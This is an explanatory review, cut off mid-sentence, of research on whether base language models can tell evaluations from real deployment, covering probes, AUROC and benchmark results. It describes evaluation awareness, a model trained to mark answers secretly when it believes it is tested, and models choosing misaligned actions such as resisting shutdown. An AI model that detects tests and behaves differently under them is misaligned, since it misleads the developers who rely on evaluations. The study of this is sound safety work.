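# Can Base Language Models Tell Tests from Deployment Before Post-Training?

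## Base models, post-training, and what it means to tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated rather than used normally. Developers rely largely on tests to decide whether to release a model, and those tests would be misleading if the model behaved differently with real users. Most research on the subject studies finished assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT. A smaller body of work asks whether base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to be assistants, already distinguish test material from ordinary use. The published answers conflict, partly because researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for several different measurements.

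### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights solely to make the token that actually came next more probable. Few developers publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models were pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens.

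Many developers now add a phase called midtraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for an intermediate phase in which developers mix general text with more specialised material, often code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. The model is still trained to predict the next token. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens and deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning, so the distinction between a base model and an assistant is already a little blurred. Developers then trained Olmo 3 on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to adapt it to long documents, which completed the base model.

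Everything after that is post-training, which in Olmo 3 has three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the text, which now consists of example requests with good answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and shifts the weights so that the better one gains probability relative to the worse. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, pursues the same goal by first training a separate model to score answers.
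- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

RLVR is the stage of training that most resembles taking a test, because it grades the model's own attempts many thousands of times. In pretraining and SFT, the model learns to reproduce text that someone else supplied.

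Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the practical difference between base and post-trained models with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models produced the right name, but the base model had not been trained to treat the prompt as a question and its own output as the reply.

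Base models are awkward to study because they continue whatever text they are given. If a researcher asks one "Is this conversation a test?", it outputs a likely continuation of a document containing that question, which might be "yes", a second question, or the rest of an imaginary questionnaire. A poor score may therefore mean that the model can't tell tests from real use, or only that the question didn't elicit that ability.

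### Four claims under one name

Researchers who call a model evaluation-aware may mean that its activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text) separate two kinds of text, or that it can label a text as a test when asked. They may also mean that it represents that it is itself being tested now, or that it acts on this. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next.

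Separation in a model's activations is the least demanding sense in which it can tell a test from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task as if for a real user and as if for an AI evaluator, and computed the average difference between the resulting activations. In all six models they examined, this difference gave a direction (a linear probe) that separated benchmark questions from real user conversations better than chance in at least one layer. A model could produce this result without being aware of anything, since its activations may well separate recipes from sonnets too. The neutral term for such a finding is test-versus-deployment discrimination, which means any above-chance separation of the two kinds of prompt, in activations or in answers.

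A model that labels transcripts on request is classifying documents. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave language models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. One transcript contains a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a note that the final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive and labelled the transcript artificial. GPT-5.4 labelled it practical, on the grounds that real work is also reviewed. The stages task of the Situational Awareness Dataset also asks models to classify text, in this case by the stage of a model's lifecycle it comes from.

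The claim that a model represents its own present situation is stronger. *Taken out of context* (2023) gives a common definition of situational awareness, in which a model is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. In the best-known example, recounted by Li and colleagues, developers hid an out-of-place sentence in a long text to see whether Claude 3 Opus could retrieve it, and the model remarked that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Unlike a label on someone else's transcript, this remark is about the speaker and the present moment. But it is weak evidence that the model represents its own situation, since a model can learn to produce such sentences from stories about AI.

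Models also may not track which part of a conversation is theirs. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that only seven of 25 models recognised their own messages. Another six did not, but they had what the paper calls a self-index, an internal signal tied to the model's own role. The other twelve showed neither. A model could therefore be good at spotting test-like text but have little ability to represent that it is the one being tested.

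The claim "I am under test" is hard to define for a base model. For an assistant, it is true if the conversation came from a test program and false if it came from a customer. A base model fresh from pretraining has never been deployed, so it has no real use to contrast with its tests. Any deployments its training text describes are those of other AI systems. It is also unclear what "I" refers to, because a base model continues documents by many different writers. If the document is a chat log in which an assistant voices a suspicion, the continuation "I think this is a test" can be a good prediction of what that character would say and carry no information about the network producing it.

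In a study of base models, researchers supply every prompt, including those copied from real conversations. A model that tracked its true situation would class all of them as tests and score no better than chance. High scores on such data must therefore come from the apparent origin of the text. The same is true for assistants when the "deployment" examples are replayed logs, but a developer could compare an assistant's tests with live traffic.

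Telling a test from real use is also separate from acting on the difference. The review *AI Awareness* (2025) lists a model's sense of which stage it is in separately from its adaptation of behaviour to that stage. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish the capability to recognise an evaluation from the propensity to consider whether one is taking place and act on the answer. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model 2,587 pairs of prompts, each describing the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The hypothetical description reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Nearly all of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous replies.

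The model may not have been responding to a test, since "hypothetical" and "under evaluation" are different ideas. In another experiment in the same work, Nayan and colleagues put harmful requests to 35 models and varied the framing. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Models acting on the difference between tests and real use would probably have responded differently to the two statements. The similar drops look more like a general response to a warning that the answer matters.

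Across the models in the same study, how well a model labelled transcripts was not significantly correlated with how well a probe could read the distinction between tests and real use from its activations (rank correlation of −0.11).

### Reading an AUROC

Most of these studies report results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen item of one class above a randomly chosen item of the other.

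Suppose that some method gives each prompt a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more test-like. Three test prompts receive 65, 60 and 35, and three deployment prompts receive 45, 30 and 25. Each test prompt can be compared with each deployment prompt, which makes nine pairs:

| | Deployment: 45 | Deployment: 30 | Deployment: 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 65 | correct | correct | correct |
| Test: 60 | correct | correct | correct |
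| Test: 35 | wrong | correct | correct |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a correct pair. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a score that carries no information gives 0.5 on average, because it gets half the pairs right by chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the score carries information but ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

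AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the wording of a question makes a model more inclined to answer "test", raising every score by 30. With a cut-off at 50, the method classified five of the six prompts correctly before the increase. Now it labels all six as tests and gets three right, but the AUROC is still 8/9. Li and colleagues chose the measure because asking about evaluation may itself push answers towards "evaluation". They acknowledge that it only partly solves this problem, since the order can change if the question raises the scores of some deployment transcripts more than others. A high AUROC also doesn't show which property of the texts produced the ranking.

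EvalDetectBench offers a comparison for base models. It covers twelve post-trained models, the newest from March 2026, and has 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts, which make about 137,500 pairs with one of each. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, about as good as the ranking in the table above. The newest model scored highest within each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

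These figures show how well models label transcripts when asked to, under favourable conditions. For each model, Li and colleagues selected up to five questions that worked best on a calibration sample. They treat the result as an upper bound, because a model that cannot tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The scores also partly reflect the style of the writing. In a separate experiment on deployment transcripts alone, the identity of the model that had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

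### Why the origin matters

All twelve of those models had been through post-training, so their scores cannot show where the ability came from, which affects what developers can do about it. If models learn the distinction in pretraining, they would keep it even if a developer removed every test-like example from SFT and RLVR. The developer would have to change the pretraining data or make tests realistic enough that the model could not tell them from real use. If models learn the distinction in post-training, a different recipe might prevent it from forming. Published findings seem to point both ways. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the distinction is already present in the Olmo 3 base models and grows stronger with SFT, while Nayan and colleagues name instruction tuning (their term for training of the SFT kind) as the main driver. Both could be right, since the first result is based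 on activations and the second on answers. Lambert describes a view of post-training as elicitation, in which it draws out and amplifies what the base model already contains, though he thinks the view fits light post-training better than the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. On that view, a model could learn the distinction in pretraining and learn to use it in its answers during post-training. Changing only post-training might then produce a model that still makes the distinction internally but no longer reports it.

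## Why next-token prediction could teach a model to recognise tests

There is good reason to expect a base model to distinguish tests from other text, even though pretraining does not label tests or explicitly train the model to identify them. Tests follow conventions, so a model that recognises a test early in the document can better predict the rest of it.

### Inferring the source of a text

Training text comes from many sources, such as different websites, authors and genres, and what is likely to come next depends on the source. For example, after a question with four lettered options, the next line probably begins with "Answer:" if the text is from a benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models), but is more likely to be a request for help if it is from a homework forum.

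When the source is unknown, probability theory determines the best prediction. It is a mixture, in which each possible source s contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable that source is given the text so far:

p(next | text) = Σₛ p(s | text) × p(next | text, s)

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(s | text) is proportional to how common source s is, multiplied by how likely s was to produce the text. The weights therefore shift as the text goes on.

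The last premise is that training moves the model towards this best prediction. At each position the loss is −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the average loss, and a model whose predictions used the same weights whatever it had read would have a higher average loss than one that updated them.

Suppose that benchmark items make up 1% of documents, and that a certain opening is 500 times as likely in a benchmark item as in other documents. Seeing that opening raises the odds that a document is a benchmark item from 1:99 to 500:99, a probability of about 0.83. Suppose also that the next token is "Answer:" with probability 0.6 in benchmark items and 0.01 in other documents.

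| | Ignoring the opening | Using the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a benchmark item | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Probability that "Answer:" comes next | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| Loss if it does | 4.1 nats | 0.7 nats |
| Loss if it does not | 0.02 nats | 0.7 nats |

Using the opening lowers the model's loss by about 3.5 nats when "Answer:" comes next. It raises the loss by about 0.7 nats when another token comes next, because the model has put half its probability on "Answer:". Averaged across all documents with this opening, the loss at this one position falls by about 1.4 nats.

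The figures are invented, but the result is not very sensitive to them. If benchmark items were ten times rarer, the reduction in loss when "Answer:" appeared would still be about 3.0 nats. But it would occur in fewer documents, and because the training loss is averaged over everything the model reads, the pressure to learn the distinction would be weaker.

An ideal predictor that has to infer the source also never does much worse than one that knows it in advance. Its total loss on a benchmark item of any length is on average at most ln 100 (about 4.6 nats) higher, because it always gives the item at least 1% of the probability that the benchmark source alone would give it.

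### Whether real networks do this

A real network only approximates the ideal predictor. Researchers have mostly used artificial data, where they know the true source of every text, to test how close the approximation is.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the mixture to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given a prompt that states the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this account, the model has inferred a hidden concept that the examples share, such as the style of short biographies, where a nationality tends to follow a name. The paper proves that an ideal predictor settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided each example carries enough information to outweigh the confusion caused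 by stringing unrelated examples together. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the data come from hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move through unseen states and emit tokens. Small networks trained on such data did learn in context, and the ability depended on the data having hidden concepts.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that any architecture that becomes good at next-token prediction must use context in this way. The paper groups texts into predictive states. Two texts belong to the same state if every possible continuation, however long, has the same probability after one as after the other. An ideal predictor has to distinguish between states even when they give the same probabilities for the next token, because the probabilities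 for later tokens will differ. Training therefore gives a model an incentive to register, well before the answer line, that a question comes from a benchmark.

Next-token prediction does not reward a model for distinguishing a test prompt from a real user's request if both would continue in the same way. It also does not reward grouping all tests together. A multiple-choice chemistry question and a coding exercise continue quite differently, and a model could predict both well by treating them as unrelated genres. Researchers class both as evaluations, but whether a base model has any corresponding category is an empirical question.

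When a network infers the source of a text, a linear probe can often recover that inference from the network's activations. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a toy encyclopedia with articles by three types of author. One believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both. He trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear classifier then identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's activations partway through a new article. This information also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

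Andreas also describes an example with real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings, and found a single neuron whose activation predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Andreas cautions that real language models infer such things less cleanly than his toy network did, since they still produce documents that contradict themselves.

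Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, behave similarly on artificial data. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. A linear projection of the model's residual stream, the vector it carries from layer to layer at each token, reproduced the ideal predictor's probabilities for those states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two sources that interact, with a linear fit of R² of at least 0.992 for both, where 1 is perfect. If a large base model represented tests as a source in the same way, a linear probe should find that representation.

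There is also some evidence that models learn to infer a text's source because prediction requires it. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated text from 32 artificial grammars and gave some models a label naming the grammar in about half of their training examples. Given only the first five tokens of a text, models that had never seen a label completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while models trained with full labels never did. By 25 tokens, the two groups did about equally well. The labels had apparently made it less necessary to learn to infer the grammar from a few tokens.

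Both groups nevertheless had about the same average loss on unlabelled text. The average is too coarse to show the difference between them, so we can't conclude that a model infers sources well just because it predicts well. Xie and colleagues similarly found that larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

Some developers may be reducing the need for inference in the same way. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address in front of it sped up the pretraining of models with 600 million to 8 billion weights, mainly because the addresses grouped documents by source. If the result with artificial grammars carries over, a base model trained like this might need a longer opening to recognise a test. By contrast, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public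 base models answer one benchmark question and then write out the next ones in the test set, though this mixes recognition of the source with memorisation.

### What the loss does not reward

Pretraining can reward a model for recognising documents that contain tests, but it can't score the stronger judgement that the model itself is being tested now. Everything the model sees in pretraining is training data, including exam papers and benchmark items. If part of the network did represent the model's current stage, the correct value would always be "training", and a constant value can't help predict varying text. Because no pretraining step takes place in deployment, there is also never a case where treating a text as live use, rather than as a record of someone else's use, would have improved a prediction.

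A base model that gives pages a 0.83 probability of being benchmark items is well calibrated if 83% of those pages come from benchmarks. Its calibration doesn't depend on whether a researcher supplied the page to test the model or a student pasted it in to get help with an assignment.

*Taken out of context* argues that a model also needs self-locating knowledge, which means knowing that a fact applies to itself. In the paper's example, Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know a lot about how developers test language models without applying any of it to itself. In 2023, the researchers thought that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness and could not recognise which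 stage they were in, such as testing or deployment.

They also considered, in an openly speculative appendix, how pretraining might reward a model for knowing about its own situation after all. A training set could contain a paper describing how developers built a nearly identical training set and removed any document that matched another for 2,000 tokens. If the current document has already matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token has to differ, and a model that applied the paper to its own data could predict this. The gain would be slight, and the researchers concede that a model might learn the same regularity from examples before it made use of the paper.

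They also suggest that a model may find text by similar models easier to predict if it can draw on its own workings. Or an accurate picture of the world may be neater with "I am a language model" in it than without, even if that fact never improves a prediction. Both are reasonable conjectures about how a model might learn what it is. But even if they are right, pretraining contains no examples in which the model is in use and the right prediction depends on that fact.

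### Learning about tests by reading about them

Pretraining text includes papers, code and posts that explain how developers evaluate language models. A model that learned this information might later use it to infer that an unfamiliar task is a test, even if the prompt contained none of it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, in contrast to in-context learning, where the relevant information is in the prompt.

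The early experiments in *Taken out of context* used base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, which are now several generations old. The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked each model how Pangolin would respond to an ordinary question in English. The prompt did not mention German, and the training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers.

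When the training data repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% across the seven tasks. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the same model scored 17%. Adding worked examples from other chatbots raised its score to 37% with one standard prompt, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But results varied widely across the tasks. With that prompt, the largest model always succeeded as the chatbot that recites a fixed phrase and never as the one that answers in German.

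A test rarely includes its own name, so a model would usually have to identify the test before it could apply what it had read about it. The researchers imitated this by referring to a chatbot only by an alias, such as the name of its maker. The model then had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German", and the best model scored 9%.

Another experiment was more relevant to the worry about safety tests. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin. The scoring rule awarded up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German, but the prompt did not mention German. Models fine-tuned on descriptions of Pangolin found the larger reward, and after 500 training steps 88% of their reviews were in German. Models whose fine-tuning data left out Pangolin never found it.

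In all of these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned existing models on small, purpose-written datasets because pretraining new ones would have been too expensive. To better approximate pretraining, they diluted the chatbot data with OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-3's training data. Accuracy fell only modestly even when OpenWebText made up 80% of the mixture. This suggests that the effect does not need highly concentrated data, but the remaining 20% is still far more than any particular test would make up of a real pretraining corpus.

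Later studies have tested abilities closer to recognition. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots and found that it could use them to infer which chatbot had produced a sample of text. A model would likewise have to match text to a description to recognise a test it had only read about. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. Both models had already been through post-training, so the result is weak evidence about base models.

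Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five language models that the out-of-context reasoning that lets a model draw correct conclusions from new facts can also lead it to false ones, because it links concepts whether or not they are causally connected. A model that had read many descriptions of tests might therefore treat an incidental feature of those tests, such as an invented company name, as a sign that it was being tested.

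Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, taught a model a rule about evaluation mainly through prose. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe that they are under evaluation. The model began to add the symbol itself. It also reasoned at length about whether to do so, and the researchers trained it further to remove that reasoning. They then counted how often the symbol appeared on different kinds of prompt:

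| Prompts | No added instruction | Told that it is one of the fictional models and under evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests, used as a safety test) | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 7.7% | 62.1% |

Without being told, the model responded to exam questions but not to the safety test at all. This fits the argument from source inference, since exam questions are an easily recognised genre, while a harmful request could come from anyone. But the further training included examples with and without the symbol, which may have shaped the pattern. Donnelly and colleagues also started from a reasoning model that had already been through post-training, though they call it a "base model".

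They cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention being tested. If so, counting explicit mentions would miss part of the effect. But safer behaviour on a test would not show whether the model learned about evaluations in pretraining or later.

The closest evidence from actual pretraining concerns how AI systems behave, not how developers test them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each base model was given scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, such as resisting shutdown. A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training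 data were synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51%.

The researchers wrote no documents to match some of the questions. On these questions, the documents about good behaviour still lowered the misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour made no difference. Documents can therefore change what a base model predicts an AI assistant would do, even in situations they did not cover. Adding the documents only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the pretraining run, captured most of the benefit.

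Tice and colleagues used about 2,800 documents for each matched scenario, and few evaluations have probably attracted that much discussion on the web. They warn that detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help models infer when someone is watching, and suggest that developers may want to filter out some of it. Their questions asked only what an AI assistant would do in a scenario, not whether the scenario was a test.

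## What base models answer when asked whether a text is a test

The simplest way to find out whether a base model recognises tests is to show it a text and ask whether the text is a test. In published experiments, base models have scored close to chance on this question, while instruction-tuned versions of the same models have done somewhat better. The experiments do little to show whether base models can't tell tests from deployment or just aren't answering the question, though several details suggest that failure to answer explains at least part of the low scores.

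### The stages task

In 2024 Laine, Chughtai and colleagues introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a set of tasks that test language models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. In its stages task, the model is given an excerpt and has to identify which stage of a model's lifecycle it comes from. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for a larger benchmark, *AwarenessBench*. In their example, the excerpt is a request for three to five keywords for the abstract of a computer-vision paper, with the abstract attached. The possible answers are testing or evaluation, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and deployment.

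A reader could defend more than one of these. Someone preparing a paper might well ask for keywords, but developers could write the same request for a fine-tuning dataset or a test. AwarenessBench removed items with unclear wording or debatable labels by hand and kept 1,200, on which random guessing would score 27.8%.

SAD's oversight subset has only two options, evaluation or deployment. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, describes a version with 400 items, half of each kind. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) quotes one of the texts, a request for a lecture on the critical path method, a technique for planning projects. In one wording, the question is whether the model's answer to the quoted text would probably be used to evaluate its capabilities. This wording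 addresses the model as "you", but the task is still to classify a text.

People find the task hard too. AwarenessBench tested 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students on a sample of its benchmark that included 20 stage questions. Stage judgement was the only ability on which the median model outscored the people. The comparison covered 18 models, and the paper doesn't identify any of them as a base model.

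Manek tested 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on the oversight items. Manek asked each model whether a text was more likely to come from evaluation or real deployment and told it to reply with exactly one of the two words. A program searched the reply for those words. Accuracy ranged from 0.475 for Qwen 2.5 3B, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.770 for Gemma 2 2B. Larger models were not consistently better. Gemma 2 27B, for example, scored only 0.507.

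Manek does not state whether these were base or instruction-tuned versions, so the scores can't show what post-training adds. The scores also depend heavily on how unusable replies are treated. The program could classify Llama 3.2 1B's replies on only 60% of the items. Manek left out the rest and reported an accuracy of 0.508. Counting them as errors would have lowered the score to about 0.30 (0.60 × 0.508).

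Memorisation of the benchmark seems unlikely to explain the results. Manek gave the models the first 60% of each of 50 SAD questions, and their continuations had little in common with the missing text. Gemma 2 2B, the most accurate model, had the least overlap. The models may still have read about AI evaluations more generally.

### Asking about whole conversations

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They asked nine frontier models whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts, in which a model carries out a task in several steps.

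Nayan and colleagues used 500 of the chat transcripts to run the same kind of test on 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Their study is the main source of evidence on base models because they tested several models both before and after instruction tuning. They used a bootstrap to check whether each score could be due to chance, repeatedly resampling the transcripts with repeats allowed and measuring how much the AUROC varied. By this standard, 24 of the 37 scores were significantly better than chance. They also compared every pair of models, and 381 of the 666 differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

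Models with 2 billion weights or fewer scored near chance. Above that size, AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in weights. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Letting a model reason at length before answering made no reliable difference.

Nayan and colleagues' table of representative results leaves out the base models, but they report the gain from instruction tuning for two of them. Subtracting the gain from the instruction-tuned score gives an estimate for the base model:

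| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.819 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.789 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3 14B, the best open model | 0.714 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.676 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | about 0.51 (0.676 − 0.17, arithmetic) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | about 0.49 (0.644 − 0.15, arithmetic) |

With 500 transcripts split roughly evenly between the two kinds, a model that answered at random would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55. Both base models scored well inside that range. They may have a slight ability to tell the two kinds apart that the test was too small to detect, but they show no sign of doing it nearly as well as their instruction-tuned versions.

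The estimates are also rough because the same model's score varied between experiments. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.644 in the earlier experiment and 0.676 in a later one on 500 transcripts. That difference of 0.03 is too small to explain a gap of 0.15, but it could account for much of a gap of 0.05, the smallest that Nayan and colleagues report.

### How many base models there were

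The 37 entries overstate how many models Nayan and colleagues compared before and after instruction tuning. Each Qwen3 model counts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, although the weights are the same. Qwen3, the family with the highest score, also appears only in post-trained form, so the study doesn't show how well the best detector could do before post-training.

Nayan and colleagues label Microsoft's 14-billion-weight Phi-4 "base" in their table of probe results, but elsewhere they name it among the instruction-tuned models. The other Phi-4 models on their list are explicitly instruction or reasoning versions, and this one appears to be a chat model. If so, any average for base models that includes it would mix in a post-trained model.

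This leaves the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 models, with detailed results for 11 models in both base and instruction-tuned form. Five of the 11 have 2 billion weights or fewer, and both versions score near chance at that size. So most of the evidence that instruction tuning improves detection must come from the other six pairs, which have between 3 and 12 billion weights. All 11 models are small by current standards, and a larger base model might do better.

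### A missing distinction or a missing answer

Nayan and colleagues' results support their conclusion about instruction tuning if "detection" means answering a question correctly. But instruction tuning teaches a model to answer all kinds of questions, so it would probably raise the score of a base model that already distinguished tests from deployment and could not reliably report the difference.

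Their experiments with rewritten prompts show how unreliable the answers were. They took the SAD oversight items and added an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with one field for step-by-step reasoning and another for the final answer. The instruction was the same for every item, so it gave no clue about which ones were tests. Some of the base models nevertheless changed their answers drastically:

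| Base model | Change in share of "yes" answers (points) | Change in accuracy on evaluation items | Change in accuracy on deployment items | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +99.6 | +0.530 | −0.645 | −0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +100.0 | +0.020 | −0.005 | +0.007 |
| Qwen2 7B | +52.7 | +0.535 | −0.700 | −0.083 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.1 | −0.090 | +0.410 | +0.160 |

Llama 3.2 3B's share of "yes" answers rose by 99.6 points, so it must have gone from almost never answering "yes" to almost always doing so. Either way, it gave nearly every text the same answer, so its answers don't show whether it could tell which texts were tests.

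The figures are also hard to reconcile. If "yes" simply meant "evaluation", then a model that switched from never saying it to always saying it would go from 0 to 1 in accuracy on evaluation items and from 1 to 0 on deployment items. Llama 3.2 3B gained and lost much less, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. Perhaps many of the original replies contained neither "yes" nor "no" and the scoring program gave them a default label, but Nayan and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. For the effect of the JSON instruction on Gemma 3 12B Instruct, they also report a gain of 0.065 in one table and a loss of 0.082 in another. The results are better evidence that the method is unstable than of how much any model knows.

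The instruction dealt partly with format, but it ended by telling the model that its reasoning would "be evaluated for faithfulness and coherence", which could itself have encouraged the answer "evaluation". The share of "yes" answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen2 1.5B fell by 93.5 points, so the change was not limited to base models.

A different rewrite comes closer to showing why base models score badly. Nayan and colleagues put a sentence before each item stating that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation. The share of "yes" answers then changed as follows, in percentage points:

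| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −4.7 | +42.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −8.0 | +42.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.0 | +49.3 |

Nayan and colleagues treat the effect on the instruction-tuned models as damage because accuracy fell. But a model that has just read that it is undergoing testing has good reason to say so, and that answer counted as wrong on the half of the items whose correct answer was still "deployment".

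The base models barely reacted to an explicit announcement of a test, so they are unlikely to report the much subtler signs in an ordinary transcript, even if they register them. They may have been right to ignore the announcement, since the question was about the quoted text, but models that could not reliably tell which text an item was about would also have trouble with the original task. The pattern did not hold for every instruction-tuned model, as the share fell by 14 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

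In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, saying that the model was being tested. The average effect on the AUROC of the 11 base models was close to zero (−0.003, arithmetic), but base Llama 3.2 3B improved by 0.077, more than any of the other 34 models in the experiment. The added prompt did not distinguish tests from real conversations, so it can't have supplied the information behind the improvement. If the gain was more than noise, the model must already have been able to tell them apart to some extent, and the new wording helped it express this. One unusually large gain among 35 models could be luck, but we would also expect such a gain if the original prompt had failed to bring out an ability.

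Nayan and colleagues' activation probes separated the SAD items better than chance in base models too, which is another reason not to take the models' answers at face value. These reasons don't prove that the base models could have answered well, but they make scores near 0.5 weak evidence that the models lacked the distinction.

### What a fairer test would involve

A base model is more likely to answer a question if the prompt makes an answer the natural continuation. The usual method is few-shot prompting, which puts several solved examples before the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses three examples to get answers from the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, on the grounds that base models tend to be unstable when asked directly. The examples also affect how the model formats its answer. To measure this effect, the researchers ran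 each base model once with the examples' original lists and emphasis and once with the same content as plain text.

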